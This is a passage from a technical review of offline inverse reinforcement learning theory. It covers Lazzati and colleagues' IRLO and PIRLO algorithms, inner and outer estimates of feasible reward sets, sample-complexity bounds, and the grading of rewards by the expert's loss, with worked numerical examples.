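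The paper describes its bounds as nearly optimal, which is fair for the dependence on coverage and accuracy but generous for the rest. It attributes the minimum of $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ in the lower bound to a technicality in how the hard problems are built, and leaves open whether a better construction would replace it with $|\mathcal{S}|$. Lazzati and colleagues add that the lower bound doesn't depend on $\delta$, so it can't show how much more data a learner needs to be 99.9% sure instead of 67% sure. The lower bound that Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 for the simulator setting does depend on $\delta$.

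Zhao and colleagues add an exploration phase for a learner that can run its own trajectories. This phase finds a behaviour policy that covers every other policy reasonably well, and the same pessimistic algorithm is then applied to the data collected with it. The number of actions replaces $C^\star$ in the leading term, and for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ the guarantee holds along every policy simultaneously.

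### Is inverse learning harder?

The paper's title asks whether inverse reinforcement learning is harder than standard reinforcement learning, and the paper's answer for the offline setting is that it is at most slightly harder. For ordinary offline learning with a fixed horizon, Lazzati and colleagues cite a 2021 result that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^3|\mathcal{S}|C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ is the single-policy concentrability coefficient, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The bound for inverse learning along the expert's policy has the same form with an additional factor of $\log\mathcal{N}$. The algorithm also uses the same penalty as ordinary offline learning, applied to all the rewards in $\Theta$ simultaneously.

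So if $\Theta$ is small, a dataset good enough for ordinary offline learning is about good enough for estimating the mapping. If $\Theta$ contains everything, the paper's lower bound exceeds the ordinary rate when the numbers of states and actions are both larger than the horizon, provided that the two coefficients are of similar size (ordinary learning uses the worst-case form). Estimating every reward at once is then harder than finding a good policy for one of them.

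Ordinary offline learning also produces a usable policy, whereas inverse learning in this sense produces a formula whose inputs $V$ and $A$ must still be chosen. The paper shows that the formula can be estimated efficiently, but this does not establish what the expert wants.

The comparison also assumes an agent that cares only about its average total reward. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) points out that the analyses behind the ordinary rate depend on rewards adding up and on averages being linear, so they don't carry over directly to an objective that penalises risk. The calculation above uses the same two properties, so it doesn't cover an expert who would accept a lower average reward to avoid a bad outcome.

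### The objection to the target

Lazzati and colleagues object that the reward mapping the algorithm estimates is built on the older, every-state definition of the feasible set, which they regard as an unrealistic target unless the data cover everything. They also point out that the estimated rewards make the expert only nearly optimal, and even that requires the behaviour policy to be close enough to the expert's. Under partial coverage, the algorithm can't recover the mapping exactly because the penalty never shrinks at unvisited state-action pairs.

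The point about near-optimality is correct, and it is a side effect of the penalty. Suppose $a_1$ at the start has 100 visits and $a_2$ has 10,000, and that under the true reward $a_1$ is better by 0.05. The simplified penalty lowers $a_1$ by 0.1 and $a_2$ by only 0.01. If the estimated probabilities happen to be exact, $a_2$ now looks better by 0.04, although the expert never plays it. The damage is limited. If the estimate is never too high and is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth along the expert's policy, then

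$$V^{*}(\hat r) \;\le\; V^{*}(r) \;=\; V^{\pi^E}(r) \;\le\; V^{\pi^E}(\hat r)+\varepsilon,$$

so the expert loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the estimated reward.

The same inequalities answer part of the objection. Suppose the data cover the expert's path, the number of trajectories grows without limit, and the analyst lets $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero. The penalties on the expert's path then vanish, and in the limit the expert is exactly optimal from the start. This is true in every environment that the data can't rule out, and not only in the true one. In each of these environments, the estimate is at or below the reward that the true formula would give there, and it matches that reward wherever the expert goes. So each limiting reward belongs to the sub-feasible set, the set of rewards that are certain to explain the expert's behaviour. (This allows rewards outside the range from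 −1 to 1, which the mapping does anyway.)

The demand for optimality in unvisited states also affects the output less than the definition suggests. The distance counts only states on the evaluation policy's path, so other states add nothing to the error. In states where the expert has given no feedback, the algorithm has no expert actions on its list, so it lets the analyst make any action the best one. For example, the every-state definition excluded the earlier reward that favoured $a_2$ in $s_2$, a state the expert never visits but where it would play $a_1$. With expert-only data and the simplified penalty, the algorithm can still produce exactly this reward, from $V(\text{start})=V(s_2)=1$, $V(s_1)=0$, $A(\text{start},a_2)=A(s_2,a_1)=1$ and zero for the other values of $A$.

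The rest of the objection still holds. At unvisited pairs, the estimates stay below the true rewards no matter how much more data of the same kind is added, so the pleasant action with the bad destination keeps its reward of −1.25. With a finite dataset, the learner also can't be sure that any particular reward the algorithm returns makes the expert exactly optimal. Lazzati and colleagues get that assurance by applying pessimism to whole sets of rewards instead of lowering the rewards one pair at a time.

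## Inner and outer estimates of the feasible set

No algorithm can list infinitely many rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues give their estimates as a membership test. The analyst proposes a reward, and the algorithm checks whether it belongs to the estimated sub-feasible set, whose members should be certain to explain the expert, and whether it belongs to the estimated super-feasible set, whose members might. This report calls these estimates the inner set and the outer set because the true feasible set should lie between them.

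The test has two versions. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) treats the estimated transition probabilities as exact, while PIRLO, its pessimistic counterpart, allows for errors in them.

### IRLO

IRLO uses the expert's trajectories to estimate which states the expert reaches at each step and what it does there. It uses the behaviour policy's trajectories to estimate which state-action pairs occur at each step, and it takes the frequency of each next state after a pair as the transition probability. It then applies the definitions of the sub- and super-feasible sets to these estimates, treating any next state as possible after a pair that never occurs in the data.

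Applied literally, the definitions would require checking a reward in infinitely many environments. Two are enough: the one that is kindest to the untried actions and the one that is harshest. For the kindest, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes an upper value for each action:

$$Q^{+}_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \begin{cases}\sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{+}_{h+1}(s') & \text{if the data contain } (s,a) \text{ at step } h,\\[3pt] \max_{s'} V^{+}_{h+1}(s') & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

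Here $\hat p$ is the estimated transition probability. $V^{+}_h(s)$ is the upper value of the expert's action if $s$ is on the expert's path, and the highest upper value of any action otherwise. The lower values $Q^{-}$ follow the same recursion with the worst next state in place of the best. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner introduced this procedure, called extended value iteration, in 2008 for learners that explore. It is the same as ordinary planning except that each step also optimizes over the transition probabilities.

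A reward belongs to the inner set if, in every state the expert reaches, the value of the expert's action is at least the $Q^{+}$ of every other action. It belongs to the outer set if the same condition holds with $Q^{-}$ in place of $Q^{+}$. The expert's value is the same in all the environments because the behaviour data cover the expert's path. A single environment can have every untried action lead to its best destination, so a reward that is feasible in that environment is feasible in all of them. The computing time grows as $H|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, or about half a million elementary operations per reward for ten steps, 100 states and five actions.

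IRLO's weakness appears after a single play of $a_2$ in the two-step environment. Before that play, IRLO allows $q$ (the probability that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$) to be anything from 0 to 1. If the play ends in $s_2$, the estimate is $\hat q = 1$, and IRLO treats this estimate as exact. Its inner and outer sets become equal, so it classifies every reward as either feasible or infeasible.

More plays make such mistakes rarer but don't prevent them. One reward gives 0.75 for $a_2$ at the start, −1 in $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere, so the expert is optimal under it only if $q \ge 0.75$. If $q$ is 0.7, ten plays still lead to $s_2$ at least eight times in 38% of datasets, and IRLO then puts this infeasible reward in its inner set.

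### PIRLO

PIRLO is designed to avoid this error. Lazzati and colleagues require that

$$\Pr\left(\hat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R} \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}$ is the inner set, $\mathcal{R}$ the true feasible set and $\hat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}$ the outer set. They call this property inclusion monotonicity; "guaranteed inclusion" is a plainer name. An algorithm could satisfy it trivially by returning an empty inner set and an outer set that contains every reward. They therefore combine it with a requirement that both estimates approach the true sub- and super-feasible sets as the data grow.

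PIRLO collects the same counts as IRLO but replaces the single estimate $\hat p$ with a confidence set $\mathcal{C}$ of environments. An environment $p'$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$ if, for every pair in the behaviour data,

$$\sum_{s'} \left| p'_h(s'\mid s,a) - \hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\right| \;\le\; b_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta(n)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the pair. The factor $\beta$ grows only logarithmically with $n$:

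$$\beta(n) = \ln\frac{4Z}{\delta} + (S_{\max}-1)\,\ln\!\left(e\left(1+\frac{n}{S_{\max}-1}\right)\right).$$

$Z$ is the number of state-action-step triples in the behaviour policy's support, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states the policy reaches at any one step. In practice, the algorithm counts both from the data. Unvisited state-action pairs can again lead to any state.

$\mathcal{C}$ also excludes environments in which an expert action leads to a state that the expert's dataset doesn't contain at the next step. The behaviour data may still show an expert action leading to a state that the expert's trajectories missed by chance, in which case PIRLO allows that state too.

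The inner set contains the rewards that are surely feasible for every environment in $\mathcal{C}$, and the outer set contains those that are possibly feasible for at least one. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true environment and the dataset shows the expert's whole path, then by definition the true feasible set contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. Sampling error can then only make the inner set too small or the outer set too large.

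This exact version is hard to compute. Both sides of the comparison must use the same environment, but the expert's value now also varies across $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose the expert's action and an alternative can both lead to the same later state. The environment that is worst for the expert's action may give that state a low value, while the one that is best for the alternative gives it a high value. A backward pass can't make these values agree, because it fixes the later values before it reaches the earlier choice. An exact computation would have to choose the transition probabilities at one step together with the later values they multiply. Because it contains products of two unknowns, this optimisation problem is a bilinear program, which is difficult to solve in general.

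Lazzati and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side of the comparison use its own environment. The inner test compares the expert action's lowest value in $\mathcal{C}$ with the alternative's highest. The outer test compares the expert action's highest value with the alternative's lowest. Extended value iteration can compute all four values. For a visited pair, it finds the highest expected next value by moving up to $b/2$ of probability mass from the lowest-valued next states to the highest-valued one. This requires sorting the states by value, which raises the computing time only to the order of $H|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{S}|$.

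The shortcut can only shrink the inner set and enlarge the outer one, so it preserves inclusion but leaves more rewards undecided. Suppose both actions in some state are known to lead to the same next state, whose value is between 0.4 and 0.6. In any single environment that value cancels out, and the expert's action only needs an immediate reward at least as high as the alternative's. The relaxed inner test uses 0.4 for the expert's action and 0.6 for the alternative, so the expert's action needs an immediate reward at least 0.2 higher.

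### The test worked by hand

Suppose a behaviour policy tries every action in the two-step environment, so that $Z=6$ and $S_{\max}=2$, and let $\delta=0.05$. As before, the learner knows that $a_2$ leads to either $s_1$ or $s_2$. If $q$ differs from its estimate by some amount, the probabilities of both destinations change by that amount, so the confidence set allows an error of $b/2$ in $q$. After ten plays of $a_2$,

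$$\beta(10) = \ln 480 + 1 + \ln 11 \approx 9.57, \qquad \frac{b}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{9.57}{2\cdot 10}} \approx 0.69.$$

If eight of the ten plays led to $s_2$, the interval for $q$ runs from 0.11 to 1. The action $a_1$ has no such interval because PIRLO treats it as always leading to $s_1$, the only state in the expert's trajectories at the second step.

For the reward with the pleasant action and the bad destination, $s_1$ is worth 0 and $s_2$ is worth −1 at the second step. Opening with $a_1$ is worth 0, and opening with $a_2$ is worth $0.75-q$, which is 0.64 at the low end of the interval and −0.25 at the high end. The reward fails the inner test, because 0 is less than 0.64, and passes the outer test, because 0 is more than −0.25. After ten plays, it is still undecided whether the reward is feasible, whereas IRLO would accept it based on the estimate $\hat q = 0.8$.

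Ten plays are enough to reject another earlier reward, which is 1 at the start and in $s_2$ and 0 in $s_1$. Opening with $a_1$ gives a total of 1, while opening with $a_2$ gives $1+q$, which is at least 1.11 in every remaining environment, so the expert would have done better with $a_2$.

The table shows how the verdicts change with more data if 80% of the plays lead to $s_2$. It includes a milder version of the pleasant-action reward, which gives 0.5 for $a_2$ and is therefore feasible if $q \ge 0.5$. The last column gives the share of undecided rewards when the two rewards at the start and the values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as before.

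| Plays of $a_2$ | Interval for $q$ | 0.75 for $a_2$ | 0.5 for $a_2$ | Undecided rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | undecided | undecided | 25% |
| 10 | 0.11 to 1 | undecided | undecided | 21% |
| 100 | 0.56 to 1 | undecided | surely feasible | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.72 to 0.88 | undecided | surely feasible | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.77 to 0.83 | surely feasible | surely feasible | 1% |

The intervals are wide because they have to hold for every pair and every sample size at once. A standard 95% bound for $q$ alone, at a sample size fixed in advance, would allow an error of 0.43 after ten plays instead of 0.69. With fewer than five plays, PIRLO's interval excludes no values. The relaxation does not loosen the estimates in this example, because the opening actions have separate transition probabilities and the run ends after the second step.

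### Surely feasible, surely infeasible and undecided

PIRLO estimates an inner and an outer set of rewards from finite data, so its guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Under these guarantees, rewards in the inner set are feasible and those outside the outer set are infeasible. The rest are undecided.

Lazzati and colleagues propose using this division to check the output of other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which pick a single reward by some rule, and they try the check on highway driving data. The division suits this use because its guarantee holds for all rewards at once with probability $1-\delta$. The guarantee can fail only if the data misrepresent the environment or the expert's path, and whether they do doesn't depend on the reward being tested. An analyst can therefore choose a thousand candidate rewards after seeing the data and test them all without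 increasing the risk of error.

A reward can be undecided because the data contain too few visits to a relevant state-action pair, or none at all. More data of the same kind would fix the first problem but not the second. Running IRLO on the same reward helps to tell them apart, because IRLO ignores sampling error. If the reward also falls between IRLO's two sets, the likely cause is a gap in coverage, and the analyst needs a different behaviour policy or outside knowledge of where the untried action leads.

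The guarantee requires the expert's trajectories to include every state the expert ever reaches, which can't be confirmed from the data. If they miss a rare state, PIRLO doesn't test the expert's action there, and its inner set may contain rewards under which that action is a mistake. The mistake would lower the expert's average return only slightly, but the reward would still be infeasible.

### Two uses of pessimism

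PIRLO applies pessimism differently from the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues. Their algorithm computes rewards from estimated transition probabilities, so the rewards may be wrong, and it lowers them to be safe. In PIRLO, the analyst supplies the reward, so only the judgment of whether it is feasible can be wrong. PIRLO therefore leaves the reward unchanged and makes that judgment harder to reach.

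Lowering each value makes a reward safe to plan with, but the expert may be only nearly optimal under it. Shrinking the inner set guarantees that the expert is exactly optimal under every reward left in it, even when there is too little data to determine much about most rewards. Enlarging the outer set guarantees that it still contains the expert's actual reward, whatever that reward is.

With no plays of $a_2$, the pleasant action with the bad destination, lowering turned its reward from 0.75 into −1.25, which looks like strong dislike. PIRLO keeps the 0.75 and reports that the data can't determine whether it explains the expert's behavior. This is a more honest description of a person's preferences, but a less complete one, because PIRLO tests only the rewards that somebody proposes. The two methods can be combined by generating candidates with Zhao and colleagues' formula and checking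 them with PIRLO.

Lazzati and colleagues also point out that their estimates, unlike the lowered rewards, converge to their target. The estimates converge partly because the chosen target already allows for missing coverage.

### Distances between rewards and between sets

Measuring how fast the estimates converge requires a distance between sets of rewards, which requires a distance between individual rewards. Lazzati and colleagues allow rewards of any size instead of limiting them to between −1 and 1, so any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible. If a reward in one feasible set lies 0.1 away from another set, multiplying it by 1,000 puts it 100 away, so the distance between two different feasible sets would be infinite. They therefore divide the distance between two rewards by $M$, the largest absolute value that either reward takes.

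One of their distances takes the largest gap at each step and adds up the steps:

$$D_{\max}(r,\hat r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_h \max_{s,a}\left|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\right|.$$

The other weights the gaps at visited pairs by how often the behaviour policy visits them, and adds the largest gap at any unvisited pair:

$$D_{\text{avg}}(r,\hat r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_h\left(\sum_{s,a} d^b_h(s,a)\left|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\right| + \max_{(s,a)\text{ unvisited}}\left|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\right|\right).$$

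The distance can count unvisited pairs in full, even though the learner knows least about them, because the sub- and super-feasible sets already treat those pairs as unknown, so IRLO makes no error there. Dividing by $M$ means the distance can violate the triangle inequality, but only by a bounded factor.

Suppose that $q=0.8$, the learner estimates it as 0.7, and the behaviour policy opens with $a_2$ in 5% of runs. With the pleasant-action reward, opening with $a_2$ has value $0.75-0.8=-0.05$. In the estimated environment, a reward of 0.65 for $a_2$ gives the same value, $0.65-0.7=-0.05$. The two rewards differ only at this pair, by 0.1, and $M=1$, so $D_{\max}$ is 0.1 and $D_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.005.

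A small $D_{\max}$ is useful for planning because if an agent acts optimally for $\hat r$, its loss under $r$, divided by $M$, is at most $2D_{\max}$ from any state. The limit from $D_{\text{avg}}$ is $2D_{\text{avg}}/\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the behaviour policy's smallest non-zero visitation probability. If the behaviour policy in the example also plays $a_2$ 5% of the time at the second step, $\rho_{\min}=0.002$. The limit from $D_{\max}$ is then 0.2, but the limit from $D_{\text{avg}}$ is 5, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 4 over two steps with rewards between −1 and 1.

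For two sets of rewards, the authors use the Hausdorff distance, as Metelli and colleagues did in 2023:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}} D(r,\hat r),\ \ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\ \inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D(r,\hat r)\right\}.$$

When the estimate lies inside the set it estimates, as PIRLO's inner set should, every reward in the estimate has distance zero to that set, so only the other of the two terms matters. An algorithm meets the accuracy requirement if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its inner set is within $\varepsilon$ of the true sub-feasible set and its outer set is within $\varepsilon$ of the true super-feasible set.

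### How many trajectories the algorithms need

The expert's dataset and the behaviour policy's dataset have separate requirements. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of expert trajectories that suffices for either algorithm is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\rho_E)\bigr)},$$

where $\rho_E$ is the probability with which the expert visits the rarest pair on its own path. The error $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear. The learner uses these trajectories only to find out which states the expert reaches and what it does there, and once it has seen each state, more of them add nothing.

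The behaviour trajectories are also needed to estimate the transition probabilities, and the number required does depend on $\varepsilon$. The table omits constants, and $L$ stands for $\ln(1/\delta)\,(\ln(1/\delta)+S_{\max})$. $\rho_{bE}$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair on the expert's path.

| Algorithm | Error in $D_{\text{avg}}$ | Error in $D_{\max}$ |
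|---|---|---|
| IRLO | $H^3ZL/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4L/(\rho_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$ |
| PIRLO | $H^3ZL/\varepsilon^2 + H^6L/(\rho_{bE}\,\varepsilon^2)$ | $H^4L/(\rho_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2) + H^6L/(\rho_{bE}\,\varepsilon^2)$ |

Every entry also has a term for finding the behaviour policy's support. This term has the same form as the requirement for the expert, with $\rho_{\min}$ in place of $\rho_E$.

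The proof for IRLO generalises the step from 0.75 to 0.65. For each reward in the true sub-feasible set, it constructs a reward that has the same Q-values in the estimated environment and therefore passes the estimated test. The two rewards differ at a visited pair only by the error in the expected value of the next state. After division by $M$, this is at most $H$ times the error in the transition probabilities, or about $H\sqrt{L/(\tau d^b)}$ for $\tau$ trajectories. Weighting by $d^b$ and adding up gives

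$$H\sqrt{\frac{L}{\tau}}\ \sum_{h,s,a}\sqrt{d^b_h(s,a)} \;\le\; H\sqrt{\frac{L}{\tau}}\,\sqrt{HZ},$$

because there are $Z$ terms in the sum and the visitation probabilities add up to 1 at each of the $H$ steps. Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^3ZL/\varepsilon^2$. Rare pairs do little harm here because their large errors have small weights. In $D_{\max}$ they count in full, so $1/\rho_{\min}$ replaces $Z$. Since $Z$ can be as large as $H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, the bound for $D_{\text{avg}}$ can also grow as the fourth power of the horizon.

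If the expert's own policy generated the behaviour data, $Z$ is only the number of state-step pairs the expert reaches and does not involve the number of actions. However, expert-only data give much less informative sets.

Guaranteeing inclusion adds the $H^6$ term. PIRLO compares the expert's path under unfavourable transitions with alternatives under favourable ones. The resulting error can be of order $H$ at each step of the expert's path. It accumulates over the remaining steps, and the distance sums it over all steps, which gives $H^3$ before squaring. The rarest state-action pair on the path determines the error's size even in $D_{\text{avg}}$, because an untried action might lead straight to the state the learner is least certain about.

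Suppose there are ten steps, 100 states and five actions, and the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair at every step, so $Z=5{,}000$. Let $\rho_{bE}=0.01$ and $\rho_{\min}=0.0001$. In $D_{\text{avg}}$, IRLO's term is $5\times10^6$ and the extra term is $10^8$, so inclusion multiplies the requirement by 21. In $D_{\max}$, IRLO's term is also $10^8$, so inclusion only doubles the requirement. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor $L$ is about 300, and PIRLO's bound is about 30 billion trajectories in $D_{\text{avg}}$ and about twice that in $D_{\max}$.

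No real dataset is that large, but PIRLO's verdicts don't require that much data. The bounds give the sample sizes at which the inner and outer sets are close to the best possible ones. The proof of inclusion requires only that the data reveal both supports and that the confidence intervals hold, which they do at any sample size. In the example, about 130,000 behaviour trajectories are enough to reveal the behaviour policy's support. About 9,000 expert trajectories are enough to reveal the expert's support if the expert reaches ten states at each step and the rarest of them once in a thousand runs. With datasets of that size, the analyst can trust a verdict of "surely feasible" or "surely infeasible", though many rewards may get neither.

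Lazzati and colleagues describe a variation that needs only one dataset. The expert labels each step with its own action, and the data must contain every next state that can follow an expert action. In another variation, which may suit some purposes, each matched pair of rewards agrees exactly at unvisited state-action pairs, as in the proof for IRLO. This raises the extra term for PIRLO from $H^6$ to $H^8$.

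A more practical variation treats pairs that the behaviour policy visits with probability below some threshold as if it never visited them. The sets are then looser than the data would allow, but the threshold replaces $\rho_{\min}$ in the bounds, so a very rarely tried action no longer inflates the requirement. In the example, a threshold of 0.001 would cut IRLO's requirement in $D_{\max}$ by a factor of ten. The threshold can't exceed the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair on the expert's path.

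Both algorithms keep counts for every state-action pair at every step, so they apply only to finite problems of moderate size. Lazzati and colleagues left larger problems to future work. Kim and colleagues have since proposed an offline algorithm for high-dimensional problems that learns from several imperfect demonstrators and uses function approximation instead of tables. They report experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning language models.

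### The missing lower bound

In 2024, no lower bound was known for comparison with these results, and Lazzati and colleagues wrote that one was needed to determine whether their algorithms are optimal. They reviewed the literature again in 2025 and credited the simulator setting with matching upper and lower bounds, but described the offline sets only as the tightest learnable ones. That result concerns what a learner can determine from unlimited data, not how many trajectories it needs.

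Part of the requirement is unavoidable in $D_{\max}$. Suppose the behaviour policy starts with $a_2$ with probability $\rho$, and $q$ is either 0 or 1. With probability $(1-\rho)^n$, none of the $n$ trajectories in a dataset starts with $a_2$, and the dataset then looks the same for both values of $q$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, no estimate is accurate for both values, so the learner fails for one of them with probability at least $(1-\rho)^n/2$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires at least $\ln(1/(2\delta))/\ln(1/(1-\rho))$ trajectories, which has the same form as the term for finding the support.

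IRLO's main term in $D_{\text{avg}}$ also looks reasonable compared with the simulator bound of Metelli and colleagues. If we count a trajectory as $H$ observations and divide the allowed error evenly among the steps, $H^4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories become $H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ observations, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error allowed per step. This matches the order of their bound. The comparison is loose, because $D_{\text{avg}}$ gives less weight to errors at rarely visited state-action pairs than their distance does.

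We are least sure that the $H^6$ term is necessary. Lazzati and colleagues obtain a tighter bound for the outer set when they drop the relaxation, so part of the term may come from the relaxation, which makes the test fast. Without a lower bound, we can't tell how much of the term is unavoidable for algorithms that guarantee inclusion.

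## Grading rewards by the expert's loss

PIRLO classifies a reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided, but it doesn't distinguish a reward that narrowly fails from one that fails badly. Lazzati and colleagues gave an example in 2025 of a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and who chooses the muffin. Two candidate rewards both give 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, but one gives 0.99 for the muffin and the other gives 0. Both are infeasible because the cake would have been the better choice. But the first reward describes the person fairly well, while under the second, choosing the muffin is a serious mistake.

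They therefore grade each reward by the expert's loss under it, which is the best possible expected total minus the expert's own:

$$\ell(r) = V^{*}(r) - V^{\pi^E}(r).$$

The paper calls this loss non-compatibility, because a larger value means a worse fit. It is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. The start-state feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a loss of zero. If we instead accept every reward with a loss of at most $\Delta$, the set grows gradually as $\Delta$ increases.

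The grade depends only on how well the expert's policy does. A third reward, with 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup, also has a loss of 0.01. It leads to the opposite prediction about what the person would eat if the muffins ran out, but someone who always eats muffins hasn't shown whether they prefer cake or soup.

The grade also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the second reward by 100 cuts its loss to 0.01, so any reward can pass a positive threshold if it is scaled down enough. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, considered dividing the expert's total by the best total instead. That ratio doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but it changes when a constant is added to the reward. They also show that any function of these two totals that is unaffected by both changes can only indicate which total is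 larger. Dividing the loss by the gap between the best and worst possible totals would remove both effects, but the learner would then have to estimate the worst total too. The analyst should put all candidates on a common scale before comparing their losses.

### Experts who make mistakes

People rarely act optimally, and the loss can allow for this. Suppose the analyst knows that the expert's loss under the true reward is between $L$ and $U$. The grade is then the distance from the loss to that range:

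$$\ell_{L,U}(r) = \min_{x\in[L,U]} \left|\,\ell(r) - x\,\right|.$$

If we know that the muffin eater's loss is between 0.005 and 0.05, the loss under the first reward is within this range, and the loss under the second is outside it by 0.95. Under the zero reward, every choice is optimal, so the loss is zero, which is 0.005 below the range. A lower limit above zero therefore excludes constant rewards, which are always feasible when the expert is assumed to be perfect.

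Imperfect demonstrators can also supply information that a perfect one can't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes an optimal expert together with others whose losses have known upper limits. It finds that the extra demonstrators can make the feasible set much smaller. This is because, in the reward mapping, the optimal expert reveals only that $A$ is never negative, but any other demonstrator's loss is a weighted sum of $A$, so a limit on that loss is also an upper limit on $A$.

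In the two-step environment with $q=1$, suppose a second demonstrator always takes $a_2$ first and loses at most 0.1. Then $A(\text{start},a_2)$ is at most 0.1. This bound rules out the worked example's reward, where $A(\text{start},a_2)$ is 0.5, and the penalty reward, where it is 1. The bound doesn't restrict $V$.

Kim and colleagues don't assume an optimal expert and use only the demonstrators' declared limits on their loss. They give a condition under which adding a demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set. Consider a reward that gives the same amount for every state-action pair the earlier demonstrators visited and nothing for any other pair. Those demonstrators all collect the maximum under this reward, so their data can't exclude it, although it only reflects which pairs they visited. A new demonstrator that spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its time on other pairs loses that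 fraction of the maximum. If its declared limit is lower than this loss, the reward is no longer feasible.

They tested the approach on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Truly optimal behaviour lost 0.389 under the recovered reward with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, the loss only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. In a similar test, a language model learned from demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The recovered model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

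All these methods depend on the declared limits. If a demonstrator is worse than its limit allows, the constraint excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits, starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance. That may produce a useful policy, but a tuned limit is weak evidence of how well the demonstrator performed.

### Why large environments defeat the feasible set

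Lazzati and colleagues say they change the target mainly because realistic problems are so large. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle very many states if the problem has some structure. In a linear environment, the learner knows $d$ features of every state-action pair, and both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in those features. The amount of data needed then depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. But the same structure doesn't make the feasible set learnable, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner has a simulator that reveals the expert's action in any state it queries.

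The proof uses one-step runs that start in a state drawn uniformly from $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. The only feature equals 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in every state. A linear reward therefore assigns $a_1$ the same value $\theta$, between −1 and 1, in every state, and assigns $a_2$ the value 0. If the expert plays $a_1$ everywhere, the feasible rewards are those with $\theta \ge 0$. If the expert plays $a_2$ in just one state, that state requires $\theta \le 0$ and the others still require $\theta \ge 0$, so only the zero reward is feasible. The two feasible sets are 1 apart in the Hausdorff metric, so every estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

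Suppose the expert plays $a_1$ everywhere and the algorithm asks about $n$ states. There must be some state that it fails to ask about with probability at least $1-n/|\mathcal{S}|$. When it misses that state, its output is the same as it would be for an expert who plays $a_2$ there, so the output is off by at least 0.5 for one of the two experts. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least $1-n/|\mathcal{S}|$, and keeping both at or below $\delta$ requires

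$$n \;\ge\; (1-2\delta)\,|\mathcal{S}|.$$

With a million states and $\delta=0.05$, the learner needs 900,000 queries. If $\delta$ is below $1/(2|\mathcal{S}|)$, it must query every state.

The feasible set is hard to learn here because one unusual choice by the expert can shrink it from a whole range of rewards to the zero reward. The same choice has almost no effect on the loss. With $\theta=1$ and a million states, an expert who makes one such choice has a loss of one millionth.

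Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts whose loss lies in a known range, but this construction gives a much weaker limit in that case. With a thousand states and a loss between 0 and 0.1, the feasible values of $\theta$ run from −0.1 to 1 for the first expert and from −0.1001 to 1 for the second. The sets differ by only 0.0001, so tolerating a small loss removes most of the instability in this example. The learner has to search for the unusual state only if it needs an error below about half that difference.

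The 2024 paper considers whether further assumptions help when the expert is perfect. Requiring similar states to have similar features doesn't help, because all states in the example already have the same features. If the learner knows the expert's whole policy, however, the number of exploratory runs it needs depends on $d$ but not on $|\mathcal{S}|$.

### Grading one reward at a time

CATY-IRL, short for "compatibility for inverse reinforcement learning", is the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues proposed for a learner that has expert trajectories and can also explore. It first explores without a reward, collecting data from which it can later estimate the best possible total for any reward. An analyst then proposes a reward $r$. The algorithm adds up $r$ along each expert trajectory and averages the sums to estimate the expert's total. It then estimates the best total for $r$ from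 the exploration data and subtracts the expert's total to get the expert's loss. It accepts $r$ if this loss is at most a threshold. If each estimated total is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true value, the estimated loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the true loss.

The expert's average total can be estimated without seeing every state, because a state the expert rarely reaches hardly affects it. With rewards between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

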